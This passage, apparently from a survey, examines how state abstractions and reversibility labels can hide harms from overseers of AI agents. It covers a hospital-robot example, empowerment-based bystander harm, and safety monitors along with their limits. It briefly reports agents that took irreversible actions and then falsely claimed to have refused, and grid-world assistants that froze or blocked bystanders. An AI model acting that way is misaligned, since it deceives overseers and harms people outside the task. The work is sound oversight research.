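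Zhai and colleagues propose that an agent return to the point just before its first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with a new instruction. In tests with simulated tools, this scored about as well as starting again (averages of 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5) and discarded far fewer completed steps per run (0.78 versus 11.4).

### When reading closes off a choice

These schemes generally treat reading as the safest kind of action. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested a case where it isn't. Agents played short stories in which they could read some records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever they had read stayed true, so reading a record could lock in the fact they needed to change.

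In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that someone has probably left behind in a hall. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that it will see the head still on its stand and no longer be able to load it. Looking therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Across 30 stories of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seemed to understand the rule, because after reading the record they gave up on the blocked change, though Sonnet sometimes tried it while predicting that it would fail. Stating once in the rules that reading can make changes impossible cut these three models' harmful reads by a third to a half. Attaching the same reminder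 to every record cut their rate to between 1% and 6%, but didn't help GPT-4o-mini.

The time-travel setting is artificial, but Zhang gives everyday parallels. Opening a message can send a read receipt to the sender, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. Software that automatically approves every read-only tool would give a person no chance to consider such effects. The results suggest that a warning might work better on each tool than in the agent's general instructions, but Zhang didn't test this with real tools.

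### Severity, consent and the people affected

In the hospital robot example, whether a route counts as irreversible depends on what the designer wants to restore. Under a strict reading, all three routes are irreversible because the robot can't get back to S, where the medicine is undelivered, so the label can't distinguish the harmless route from the other two. If the designer asks only whether the garden can return to its earlier condition, only crossing the garden is irreversible. If the designer asks only whether the patient can return to being undisturbed, no route is irreversible, because the model doesn't record past frights.

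An overseer can learn from an accurate label whether a mistake could be corrected, but not how bad it would be. A thank-you note sent to the wrong colleague is irreversible and hardly matters. Switching off a patient alarm is easy to reverse, but someone could die in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility shouldn't replace judgments of severity. Their scheme covers some of these cases by putting changes to access and availability in R3, which requires the agent to ask before acting.

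Whether an action can be undone is also separate from whether anyone consented to it. A payment that a customer requested and one that nobody requested can have the same label. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) therefore measures the chance that an agent takes an irreversible action without the required authorization, instead of counting all irreversible actions as failures. Overseers also need to check what the agent did, not just what it reports, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

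A properly authorized action may still affect people who had no part in the decision. Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by whether the person or agent responsible can restore what the action changed. If a user approved an email that reveals a colleague's illness, the R4 label would correctly mark it as impossible to take back. But an email about the user's own illness would get the same label, so the overseer would have to read the message to find out whose privacy was at stake.

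## Which morally relevant differences disappear?

The email about a colleague's illness and the email about the user's own illness have the same label, so anyone who sees only the label has to judge them alike. An overseer who sees only abstract states has the same problem, and a short argument shows how far off their judgement can be.

Let m(s) be the moral value of state s, on whatever scale the overseer accepts. Let j be a judgement based on the abstract state alone. If an abstraction merges x and y, then j is the same for both, and

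|j − m(x)| + |j − m(y)| ≥ |m(x) − m(y)|

The two errors must add up to at least the gap between the two values, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. More data or a cleverer overseer can't lower this limit without information from outside the abstract state.

Suppose a clean delivery (K) is worth 0, a frightened patient (H) −1, and a trampled garden (T) −5. Bisimulation merges all three into one group. The single judgement with the smallest maximum error is −2.5, which is off by 2.5 for both K and T. If T had its own group, a judgement of −0.5 would be off by only 0.5 for H and K. The same problem arises without numbers. If the question is "Did the robot harm anyone?", then "yes" is wrong for K and "no" is wrong for H.

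An overseer who cares more about the average error than the worst one could overlook a large error just when they most need the judgement to be right. If 98% of deliveries end in K, 1% in H and 1% in T, a judgement of −0.06 is off by about 0.12 on average, but by almost 5 when the robot has trampled the garden.

The bisimulation metric's guarantee doesn't help, because it limits differences in the agent's value V but not in m. If V and m differ by at most c in every state, then two states at distance d differ morally by at most d + 2c. In the hospital, V is 0 in T while m is −5, so c is at least 5, and the guarantee allows a moral difference of 10 between states at distance 0.

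A moral difference can disappear because the harm is over, the reward doesn't account for whoever suffered it, the agent can't influence it, or the measure counts the wrong party's options.

### Harm that is already over

All four families describe a state by what can follow from it. H and K lead to the same later states, so their descriptions can differ only in how they count the present moment, and one step later the model has no record of the fright.

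Many moral judgements are about the past. The hospital may owe the patient an apology, and a promise binds people because they made it. Losing the colleague's database row still mattered, even though the database ended up exactly as it was before the agent acted. An agent may not need these facts about the past to plan its next move, but an overseer needs them to put things right.

A designer can record history in the state. In the hospital model, they could add two states, K2 and T2, which are like K and T except that the robot woke a patient earlier. From H or K2, action g would then lead to T2 and the other actions would lead to K2. For as long as the model runs, its state would show that the robot had woken a patient.

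Bisimulation still does not capture the fright, because K2 and T2 also give no reward and so join the group {T, H, K}. To separate them, the reward has to depend on the record. For example, a penalty of 0.5 for every step in H, K2 or T2 would put a distance of 5 between K and K2, the same distance that the garden penalty put between K and T.

Relative reachability, by contrast, now treats the fright as irreversible, even when the reward doesn't penalize it, because the robot can never get from K2 back to K. The drawback is that every event on the record becomes irreversible. If the state contained the robot's whole past, no state would ever recur, and turning left instead of right would be as irreversible as waking a patient.

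### Beings the reward leaves out

Bisimulation can merge a state in which someone is harmed with one in which no one is, even if the harm lasts for years and the state records all of it. Suppose the ward has two patients. If the robot wakes the first, he presses a call button, and a nurse comes and delays the robot's next delivery. The delay reduces the robot's reward, so bisimulation separates the resulting state from K. The second patient can't move or speak, so waking her doesn't affect the robot's reward. Bisimulation therefore merges the resulting state with K, even if she lies awake in fear all night and the state records every hour of it.

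A being's condition affects how states are grouped only if it changes the reward or how the agent gets it. The groups therefore tend to reflect people who can complain or get in the agent's way, and to leave out infants, animals and anyone else who can do neither.

The successor representation uses no reward, so it doesn't have this bias, but it also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. If the state records a hedgehog in the garden and the position of a bench, and the robot leaves both alone, the hedgehog's death counts exactly as much as moving the bench.

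### Things the agent can't change

The representations that Bastankhah and colleagues derive from empowerment can leave out anything that neither affects the agent nor is affected by it, including the pain of a patient whom a hospital robot can't help. A designer could reply that the omission is harmless. Suppose an outcome's moral value is the sum of one part that depends on what the agent controls and another that depends on the background. If the background changes in the same way whatever the agent does, it adds the same amount to the value of every plan and cancels out when the agent compares them. The overseer may then misjudge how well things are going in the hospital without misjudging which route the robot should take.

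This reply is right for a television in the waiting room, but it fails when the two parts can't simply be added together. Suppose a robot can bring a patient either fruit or a nut cake. The robot can't change whether the patient has a nut allergy, and if the model records only that the dessert has arrived, the allergy doesn't affect anything the robot controls. But the allergy determines whether the cake is harmless (worth 0) or dangerous (worth perhaps −5). Merging patients with and without the allergy forces an error of at least 2.5 in the cake's value for at least one of the two groups, which can change which dessert seems best.

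The reply also assumes that only the agent will act on the information. A delivery robot without arms can't help a patient who has fallen in a corridor, and leaving the patient out wouldn't change its route. A nurse reading the robot's log could help, but only if the patient is in the log.

### Whose options the measure counts

A measure of what remains possible can also miss a harm by covering only the agent's own options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that serve one person in a place shared with others. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, even though the assistant isn't trying to harm them.

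Yang and colleagues call the person being helped the user, and anyone else a bystander. They measure how much control a person has by effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's actions over the next few steps and the state that follows. Unlike ordinary empowerment, it is based on how the person actually chooses those actions. Let J be the bystander's discounted total of this score over all the states visited. Bystander disempowerment is then

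D = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive.

The theorem concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's control. Suppose each such action reduces that control by at least δ compared with the reference assistant, and the trained assistant chooses these actions more often, by a discounted total of η. Suppose also that everything else the trained assistant does differently increases the bystander's control by at most ε. Then D is at least ηδ − ε, so the bystander loses control overall whenever ηδ exceeds ε. For example, if the trained assistant makes ten extra choices of this kind, after discounting, and each reduces the bystander's control by 0.2 bits, the loss outweighs any gains below 2 bits.

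The theorem adds little to what it assumes, which includes the limit on the bystander's other gains. It does suggest checking how often a trained assistant makes such trades, because the result depends on that as well as on whether the assistant's surroundings allow them.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 5 × 5 grid worlds. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved to a new square whenever they reached it. Walls and boxes blocked their way, and the assistant could move the boxes. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of powers and trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

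| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two ends of the range, 27% and 96%, come from assistants with the same powers in the same layouts. The gap between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove that noise. The other assistant's objective already allowed for those movements because it was calculated assuming that the bystander moves at random.

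Assistants also disempowered bystanders without freezing them. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. It was maximizing the user's empowerment and had no information about the bystander's goal.

Two choices in the method affect how to read these rates. First, the definition uses people's actual behaviour, but the experiments estimate empowerment by simulating random moves. For each first action a person could take, the program records where they end up after three steps if they move at random after the first step and everyone else moves at random throughout. The estimate therefore depends mostly on where the assistant has left the boxes and people, and much less on how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

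The other choice is the reference assistant, which acts randomly and may free a trapped bystander by accident. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped. What counts as harm depends partly on the baseline, as it does with side-effect penalties.

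As a possible remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the original kind of assistant in 106 layouts where the latter disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer to how much weight each person should get.

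They also argue that measures based on reachability can miss this kind of harm. For example, a patient in a lift with a working button for each of two floors has 1 bit of empowerment, because her choice determines the floor. If a robot takes over the lift and sends it to either floor at random, her empowerment falls to 0. But undiscounted reachability doesn't change, because she can still get to both floors eventually.

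### Counting options

Bits measure how much a person can determine, but not whether the outcomes are worth having. If a robot blocks a patient's way to the family room and opens the way to a store cupboard instead, the patient can reach as many rooms as before.

Economists who study freedom of choice ran into the same problem. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options by how much freedom they give:

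- **Anonymity:** any two sets with a single option give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **Monotonicity:** two options give more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one from both, doesn't change which gives more freedom.

Only ranking by the number of options satisfies all three conditions. Take four options a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} and {c} give equal freedom, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} and {b, c} do too. Likewise, {b} and {d} give equal freedom, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} and {c, d} give equal freedom, although they have no options in common. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and monotonicity puts larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle".

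Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that anonymity rules out most rankings even when the other two axioms are weakened to versions that few people would dispute. Only three kinds of ranking remain: counting the options, counting them up to some maximum, and treating all sets as equally free. Foster takes this to show that we can say little about freedom without information about the options themselves.

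Amartya Sen objects to ranking sets of options only by counting them, because the quality of the options matters too. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, one set contains options that everyone considers great, terrific and wonderful, and the other contains options that everyone considers bad, awful and dismal. Counting ranks the two sets equally. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) quotes another of Sen's examples, in which someone who can have a car is offered a second one much like it but with a defective gearbox. If freedom is measured by counting options, the second car adds as much freedom as any other new option would.

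Relative reachability has a similar weakness, because it weights every lost state equally, whatever the state contains. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value access to some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Weights can't always fix the problem. In the seven-state hospital, which records past frights, the garden route makes W and K unreachable, so its penalty is 2/7, or about 0.29, with r again as the baseline. The ward route makes W, K and T unreachable, so its penalty is 3/7, or about 0.43. The garden route had the larger penalty before the model recorded past frights, but now the ward route does, although a fright is worth −1 and a trampled garden −5. The ward route loses every state that the garden route loses, and T as well, so its penalty is at least as large under any non-negative weights.

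The measure goes wrong by giving the robot no credit for still being able to reach K2, where the garden is as intact as it is in K. An auxiliary reward for keeping the garden intact would give that credit, because the robot would receive it in both states. Foster reports that the economist Klemisch-Ahlert similarly argued for comparing the characteristics of options instead of counting them.

Other rules for ranking sets of options also resemble ways of comparing states.

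| Rule | What it compares | Similar measure of states |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The number of options | Empowerment, if outcomes are certain |
| Indirect utility | The best option under one set of preferences | Optimal value, V |
| Effective freedom | The best option under each of several possible sets of preferences | Attainable utilities for several goals |
| Arrow's rule | The average value of the best option over possible preferences | Turner and colleagues' measure of power |

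Effective freedom, which Foster proposed in 1993, shows how the quality and variety of options can both matter. Foster describes a film fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. One film full of dancing and another full of fights give her more effective freedom than two films with some of each, even though counting options would rate the pairs equally, because she can always pick a film that suits her mood better.

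Kenneth Arrow's rule also accounts for preferences, but Foster notes that it can reduce to counting options if every possible preference is equally likely. Turner and colleagues' measure of power behaves similarly when each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can choose among n states and stay in the one it picks, the best state is worth n/(n + 1) on average, whatever the states contain. Random goals therefore don't show which options people would miss.

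People seem to consider both the number of options and their quality, but for different questions. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare lists of hospitals that two identical patients could choose from. For each of 15 pairs of lists, participants said which gave more freedom, which had the best hospital, and which was better overall. Rules that count options fitted most people's answers about freedom. Rules based on quality were the most common for the overall question, though people varied considerably.

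More than 80% of participants chose the freer list as better overall at least once even though they thought its best hospital was no better than the other list's. This happened in 48% of the cases where such a conflict arose. A count of options therefore measures something many people care about, but it does not give an overseer a measure of harm.

### Why options matter, and to whom

The capability approach, which Sen founded and Martha Nussbaum developed further, gives a reason to care about options. It judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be, such as moving about freely or being well nourished. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, calls these functionings, and a person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings they could choose.

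Sen contrasts this with standard economics, which would consider a shopper no worse off if every product disappeared except the one they were going to buy. Likewise, the optimal value V stays the same if a state loses every action except the best one. Sen argues against the economic view by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving, since neither is eating but only the one who is fasting could eat.

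The methods for grouping states treat this pair differently. Suppose eating brings a reward and neither person eats under their current policy. The original bisimulation metric separates them because it compares every available action, and "eat" works for only one of them. The policy-dependent metric gives them a distance of 0 because it considers only what each person does under that policy. Measures of empowerment or reachability separate them even if eating brings no reward, provided the state records whether the person has eaten.

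Sen also describes a disabled person who can't move about freely but has accepted this and takes pleasure in small things. A measure of satisfaction might not detect a problem, but a measure of options shows what the person can't do. It would also show that a frozen bystander had lost something, even if the bystander didn't mind. The best argument for grouping states by options is that it can reveal a loss of control that neither a reward nor a satisfaction score includes.

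The designer still has to decide which abilities to compare. In Sen's figures for 1984, South Africa and Mexico had similar incomes per head, $2,340 and $2,040, but life expectancies of 54 and 66 years. If the two countries were grouped by income, a single estimate of life expectancy for the group would be wrong by at least six years for one of them. Sen adds that combining different capabilities into one measure requires value judgements about their relative weights. Weighting them equally is also a value judgement.

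Gustafsson doubts that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that five plausible conditions on its value can't all hold. Gustafsson illustrates the conflict with a running example in which a rational person could prefer either buying insurance or going without, but would prefer free insurance to both.

1. Being able to buy or skip insurance gives more valuable freedom than having to buy it, because a rational person could prefer either.
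2. Adding free insurance to these two options can't make the freedom less valuable, because nothing has been taken away.
3. Having all three options gives no more valuable freedom than having only free insurance, because no rational person would choose the other two.
4. It follows that having only free insurance gives more valuable freedom than having to buy insurance.
5. But neither of those situations offers any choice, so neither can give more valuable freedom than the other.

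Step 4 needs the remaining condition, which is that if A is at least as valuable as B, and B is at least as valuable as C, then A is at least as valuable as C. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value of its own. Someone who disagrees has to reject one of the conditions. Someone who measures freedom by counting options rejects the condition behind step 3, because counting treats every extra option as a gain.

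Gustafsson accepts that freedom of choice is often useful as a means to other things. That may be enough for Yang and colleagues' assistants, because an assistant that doesn't know what a bystander wants can still help by leaving the bystander's routes open, whether or not the routes are valuable in themselves.

Neither view of freedom helps much with beings who can't choose. Sen suggests that choosing may itself be a valuable functioning, and cites Aristotle's view that lower animals act voluntarily but don't choose. If both are right, that part of the value of having options doesn't apply to lower animals. Whether they are comfortable or in pain, newborn babies and some severely disabled people can do very little to change what happens to them.

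Nussbaum extended the capability approach to animals and to people with severe cognitive disabilities, whose guardians may have to choose on their behalf. For young children, she holds that the aim can be a functioning, such as being healthy, rather than the option to have it. The approach can do this because it also considers how a being is actually doing, which measures of options leave out. A patient who can't move or call for help has 0 bits of empowerment whether she is calm or frightened. If fright is worth −1 and calm is worth 0, an overseer who sees only her empowerment has to assign both cases the same value, and will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

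## How can an abstraction keep the differences an overseer cares about?

An abstraction keeps a difference, such as the one between a calm patient and a frightened one, only if someone builds it into the grouping. A designer can make the distance between states reflect the difference, ban certain mergers, or choose the groups that best predict harm. Designers may also be able to translate the overseer's values into the agent's states, or let people correct the features as problems come up. Most of these methods require the overseer to name the difference beforehand.

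### Comparing how an agent treats different people

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) starts from the policy-dependent bisimulation distance, which compares rewards and next states under the agent's own policy. It adds a label to each state for the group a person belongs to, such as a race or gender, and calculates this distance between labelled states. As before, the distance limits the difference in value, so if it is at most ε, the agent's expected returns from the two groups differ by at most ε. This is the paper's definition of fairness, called demographic parity. Because the returns are the agent's own, for a bank that decides on loans the bound limits the difference in the profit it expects from each group, but not the difference in how the borrowers fare.

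Suppose the hospital robot gets a penalty of 0.5 for waking the man with the call button and no penalty for waking the woman who can't call anyone. If the designer puts the two patients in different groups and nothing else differs, the distance between them is 0.5, and an overseer can see from this that the robot has less reason to let the woman sleep. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for waking her reduces the distance to 0. Removing the penalty for waking him also reduces it to 0, but then the robot has no reason to let either of them sleep.

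The paper's method, Bisimulator, learns a correction to the reward that narrows the gap between groups. It can also change what the agent observes, for example by raising a disadvantaged applicant's recorded credit score more when they repay a loan. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the agent on the adjusted problem.

The researchers tested this on a simulated bank and a simulated college. The bank decides on 10,000 loan applications in a row, and each repayment or default changes the applicant's credit score. College applicants can pay to raise their test scores, which fewer people in the disadvantaged group can afford. In the table, recall is the share accepted among applicants who would have repaid the loan or graduated. PPO is the standard learning algorithm from the SafeLife tests.

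| Task | Recall in the disadvantaged group, PPO alone | With Bisimulator | Agent's return, PPO alone | With Bisimulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, repayment depends on credit score | 0.42 | 1.00 | 3,869 | 3,583 |
| Loans, repayment also depends on a hidden trait | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2,013 | 2,116 |
| College admissions | 0.22 | 1.00 | 194 | 192 |

An existing fairness method, ELBERT-PO, did almost as well, with recalls of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.92. Recall also doesn't account for the drop in credit scores when borrowers default, so a bank that lent to everyone would score 1.00.

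Changing the agent's observations made the gap between groups much smaller in the adjusted credit scores than in the real ones, so an overseer who saw only the adjusted scores would underestimate it. Correcting only the reward worked about as well and avoids this problem.

The overseer has to name the groups in advance. The theory assumes that the agent can observe each person's group and that nobody changes group during training. Deleting the sensitive attribute does not avoid these requirements, since earlier research found that it does little to prevent unfair treatment.

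### Keeping unsafe states apart

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, ban one kind of merger outright: a state that the agent has found to be unsafe can never join a safe group. Their method works in four steps:

1. The agent explores, and a label marks each unsafe state it reaches.
2. An algorithm draws boxes that cover every known unsafe state. The boxes may also cover a small share of the safe states, at most 5% or 15% in the experiments.
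3. The algorithm merges neighbouring regions only if they have the same label and each action has nearly the same chance of leading to an unsafe region from both.
4. If the agent breaks the safety requirement too often, a solver finds counterexamples, which are small parts of the abstract model where violations happen. The agent practises in these offline and gets a penalty each time it reaches an unsafe state.

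In one grid world, the abstraction reduced 3,200 states to 30, and the safety rate during exploration was 0.57, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary learner. Across four tasks, the safety rate was on average 40% higher than for ordinary learners, but the agents still often broke the safety requirement while learning. On a simulated Mars rover, the safety rate rose from 0.68 to 0.78, but the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

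Suppose that in the hospital the designer labels only the trampled garden, T, as unsafe, and all the states count as neighbours. From S, H and K, action g leads to an unsafe state and the other two actions lead to safe ones. The algorithm can therefore merge these three states, although in one the medicine is undelivered and in another a patient is frightened.

If the designer labels H as unsafe too, S and K separate, because action w now leads to harm from S but not from K. However, T and H can merge, because a run ends as soon as the agent reaches an unsafe state, so it can't go on to any other state from either one. The overseer can then see that the robot did some harm, but not which harm it did. If a fright scores −1 and a trampled garden −5, any single score for both is off by at least 2 for one of them.

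With this method, the overseer has to name the kind of harm but not where it happens, because the agent learns that by exploring. Every state counts as safe until the agent visits it and the label shows otherwise, so the robot would have to frighten a patient at least once before the abstraction could help it avoid doing so again.

### Choosing groups that predict harm

A designer can also try groupings of different coarseness and keep the one that gives the best warnings. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) did this for a monitor that watches a trained agent. The monitor puts two states in the same group if every action has the same value in both, after rounding up to the next multiple of a width d. A set of decision trees then estimates the chance of a safety violation from the groups the agent has visited so far.

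The researchers rejected grouping states by best action alone because it is too coarse for safety. In the hospital, it could put all five states in one group, leaving the monitor nothing to learn from. They also rejected bisimulation because it requires a model of the environment and too much computation to run in real time.

They tested the monitor on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. It raised an alarm when the upper end of its confidence interval for the chance of a violation reached 50%.

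| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Driving on a highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

The width d made a large difference because very small widths produced too many groups for the trees to learn from, and very large ones produced groups that carried too little information. The best width for the pole task, 0.11, reduced about 425,000 recorded states to 1,659 groups. The researchers had to find a new width for each task, because action values depend on the reward.

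In all three tasks, a violation also reduced the agent's reward, by ending the run early in the pole task and through a penalty in the other two. The tests therefore don't show whether the monitor can predict harms that have no effect on the reward.

The hospital robot example suggests that an abstraction can sometimes keep these differences. T, H and K share a group at every width, since all their action values are 0, but the monitor also keeps a record of the groups the robot was in earlier. At a width of 0.1, S and W are in different groups, so the trees could learn that a delivery does harm unless the robot has passed through W. At a width of 0.5, S and W merge, and the trees can't use this difference. Even at 0.1, the alarm comes only when the robot is already in T or H. The overseer doesn't have to choose any features, but does have to mark which training runs were harmful.

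More recent monitors, such as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), work with agents based on language models. For *ProbGuard*, experts write yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and define which combinations are unsafe. The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one combination to another. It steps in when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

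In driving tests, ProbGuard raised alarms up to 15.8 seconds in advance at a threshold that produced no false alarms. For simulated household agents, prompting the agent again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent finished fewer tasks. ProbGuard can raise alarms only about conditions that experts thought to write down.

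*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an office agent's state by the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This gives 60 states, which fixed rules sort into five risk levels. Its monitor estimates, for each of four kinds of task, how likely the agent is to reach the highest level, "violated", within a few steps. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

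However, the kind of task alone predicts violations well in this data. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every data-handling and communication task would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The 60 states may therefore add little to the monitor's accuracy.

The monitor's classifier also can't inspect the content of an action, so it may count an email as a leak even if the agent has removed everything private from it. An overseer who cares about what the email reveals needs a state that records that information.

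### Translating values into new states

An agent may replace its model of the world with a better one, and the overseer's values may then refer to states that no longer exist in it. de Blanc (2018), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a proposal that dates from 2011, suggests translating the values automatically. Each new state s corresponds to a mixture of old states, with probabilities φ(s₀ | s), and takes the average of their values:

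U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) U_old(s₀)

To find φ, de Blanc borrows the idea behind bisimulation, that each model should be able to simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match. A search program looks for the translations that minimize the total mismatch.

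In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The best translation from the new cells to the old ones matches each end with the same end. It matches the new second cell with the old second, the new fourth with the old third, and the new middle cell with a nearly even mixture of the old second and third. Under this translation, only the right end of the new corridor has value, as one would hope.

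A different goal gives a less tidy result. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the same translation would make the new second cell worth 1 and the middle cell worth about 0.5. The agent would then get about half credit for standing in the middle cell, which may not be what anyone wanted.

Even in this tiny case, different runs of the search stopped at different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten. The method is too slow for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and presents it as a way to invite others to work on the problem.

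Matching states by their behaviour can also fail to identify which state is which. Suppose a patient wakes half the time when the robot passes, and the robot's sensors can't detect whether she wakes. If the model contains both outcomes and the same things follow from each, swapping them changes none of its predictions. The right translation and the swapped one then have the same mismatch, although the swapped one would penalize the robot for leaving the patient asleep.

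The translation lets an overseer name what matters only once, in terms they already understand, without having to find it again in the agent's new model. But it can preserve a difference only if both models contain it.

### Letting people add what is missing

Robots can also learn what matters from people while they work. A common approach treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and infers the weights from demonstrations. This fails if the list of features is wrong, and *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that poorly chosen features can lead to unsafe behaviour. Learning from the full state needs no such list, but it requires many demonstrations and can pick up coincidences in parts of the state that don't matter. The paper's method therefore uses a language model to mark the relevant parts of the state and to clarify ambiguous instructions.

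*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that it is often unrealistic to specify every relevant feature before a robot starts work among people. In its method, people use language to point out a missing feature and demonstrations to show how much it matters. If the hospital robot has only the feature "delivered" and a nurse tells it not to wake patients, it can add a feature for whether they are asleep. The nurse can then guide it on a few trips to show how long a detour is worth taking to avoid waking them.

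This removes the need to name the difference in advance, but someone still has to notice the harm and report it. The patient who can't call for help depends on a nurse who happens to see her. A language model that fills in the relevant features could help, since it may know that patients need sleep. But after an instruction to hurry, it could also treat everything except the route as irrelevant.

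Overseers can also supply judgements instead of features. In a 2026 method, Overman and Bayati replace auxiliary values with the overseers' own scores.

### Checking before the evidence fades

Even if someone has named a difference, an overseer may check too late to detect it. The table shows what an overseer would see after each route from S if the robot keeps taking action r once it has delivered the medicine.

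| Time of the check | What the overseer sees | Garden | Ward | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | Full states | T | H | W |
| After one step | Groups by rewards and dynamics | Delivered | Delivered | W |
| After two steps | Full states | T | K | K |
| After two steps | Groups by rewards and dynamics | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |

An overseer who checks the full states early can tell all three routes apart. Checking one step later misses the fright, and merging the states hides the difference between the garden and the ward. If the overseer checks late and also merges the states, all three routes look the same.

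Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies this loss in longer processes, such as chip production and chains of reasoning by language models. Suppose someone sees only whether each finished item passed, and wants to know whether a particular earlier step went wrong. Let Δ² measure how different the states are just after a good and a bad version of that step. Let η be the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step. With k steps left before the final check, the difference in outcomes is at most ηᵏΔ², and the number of finished items needed is at least

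n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (ηᵏΔ²)

where ε is the total error the overseer will accept, adding the chance of a false alarm to the chance of a miss.

Merging states tends to lower η, because good and bad histories more often lead to the same groups. With Δ² = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and a step 40 stages before the check, the overseer needs at least 274 finished items if η is 0.9, but more than six million if coarser states lower η to 0.7. Merging details irrelevant to the outcome doesn't have to lower η, so the harm depends on what the designer merges.

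Repeating the process from the same starting point doesn't help much, because the repeats tend to share mistakes. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 repeats provide only about as much information as five independent ones. Earlier checks help far more. In a process with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 finished items, final tests can't reliably trace a fault back more than about 47 stages. Adding one inspection in the middle puts every stage within that range.

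Emadi proves that if every stage of a process loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced inspections are best for the step that is hardest to evaluate. If the rates differ, inspections should be closer together where information is lost faster. In a simulated process with 20 steps and three inspections, the worst-case error was 40% to 47% lower with even spacing than with other schedules.

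The overseer can plan such a schedule without knowing which step will go wrong. But in this model an inspection can use only what the abstract state records, so checking earlier can't recover a difference that the designer removed by merging states.
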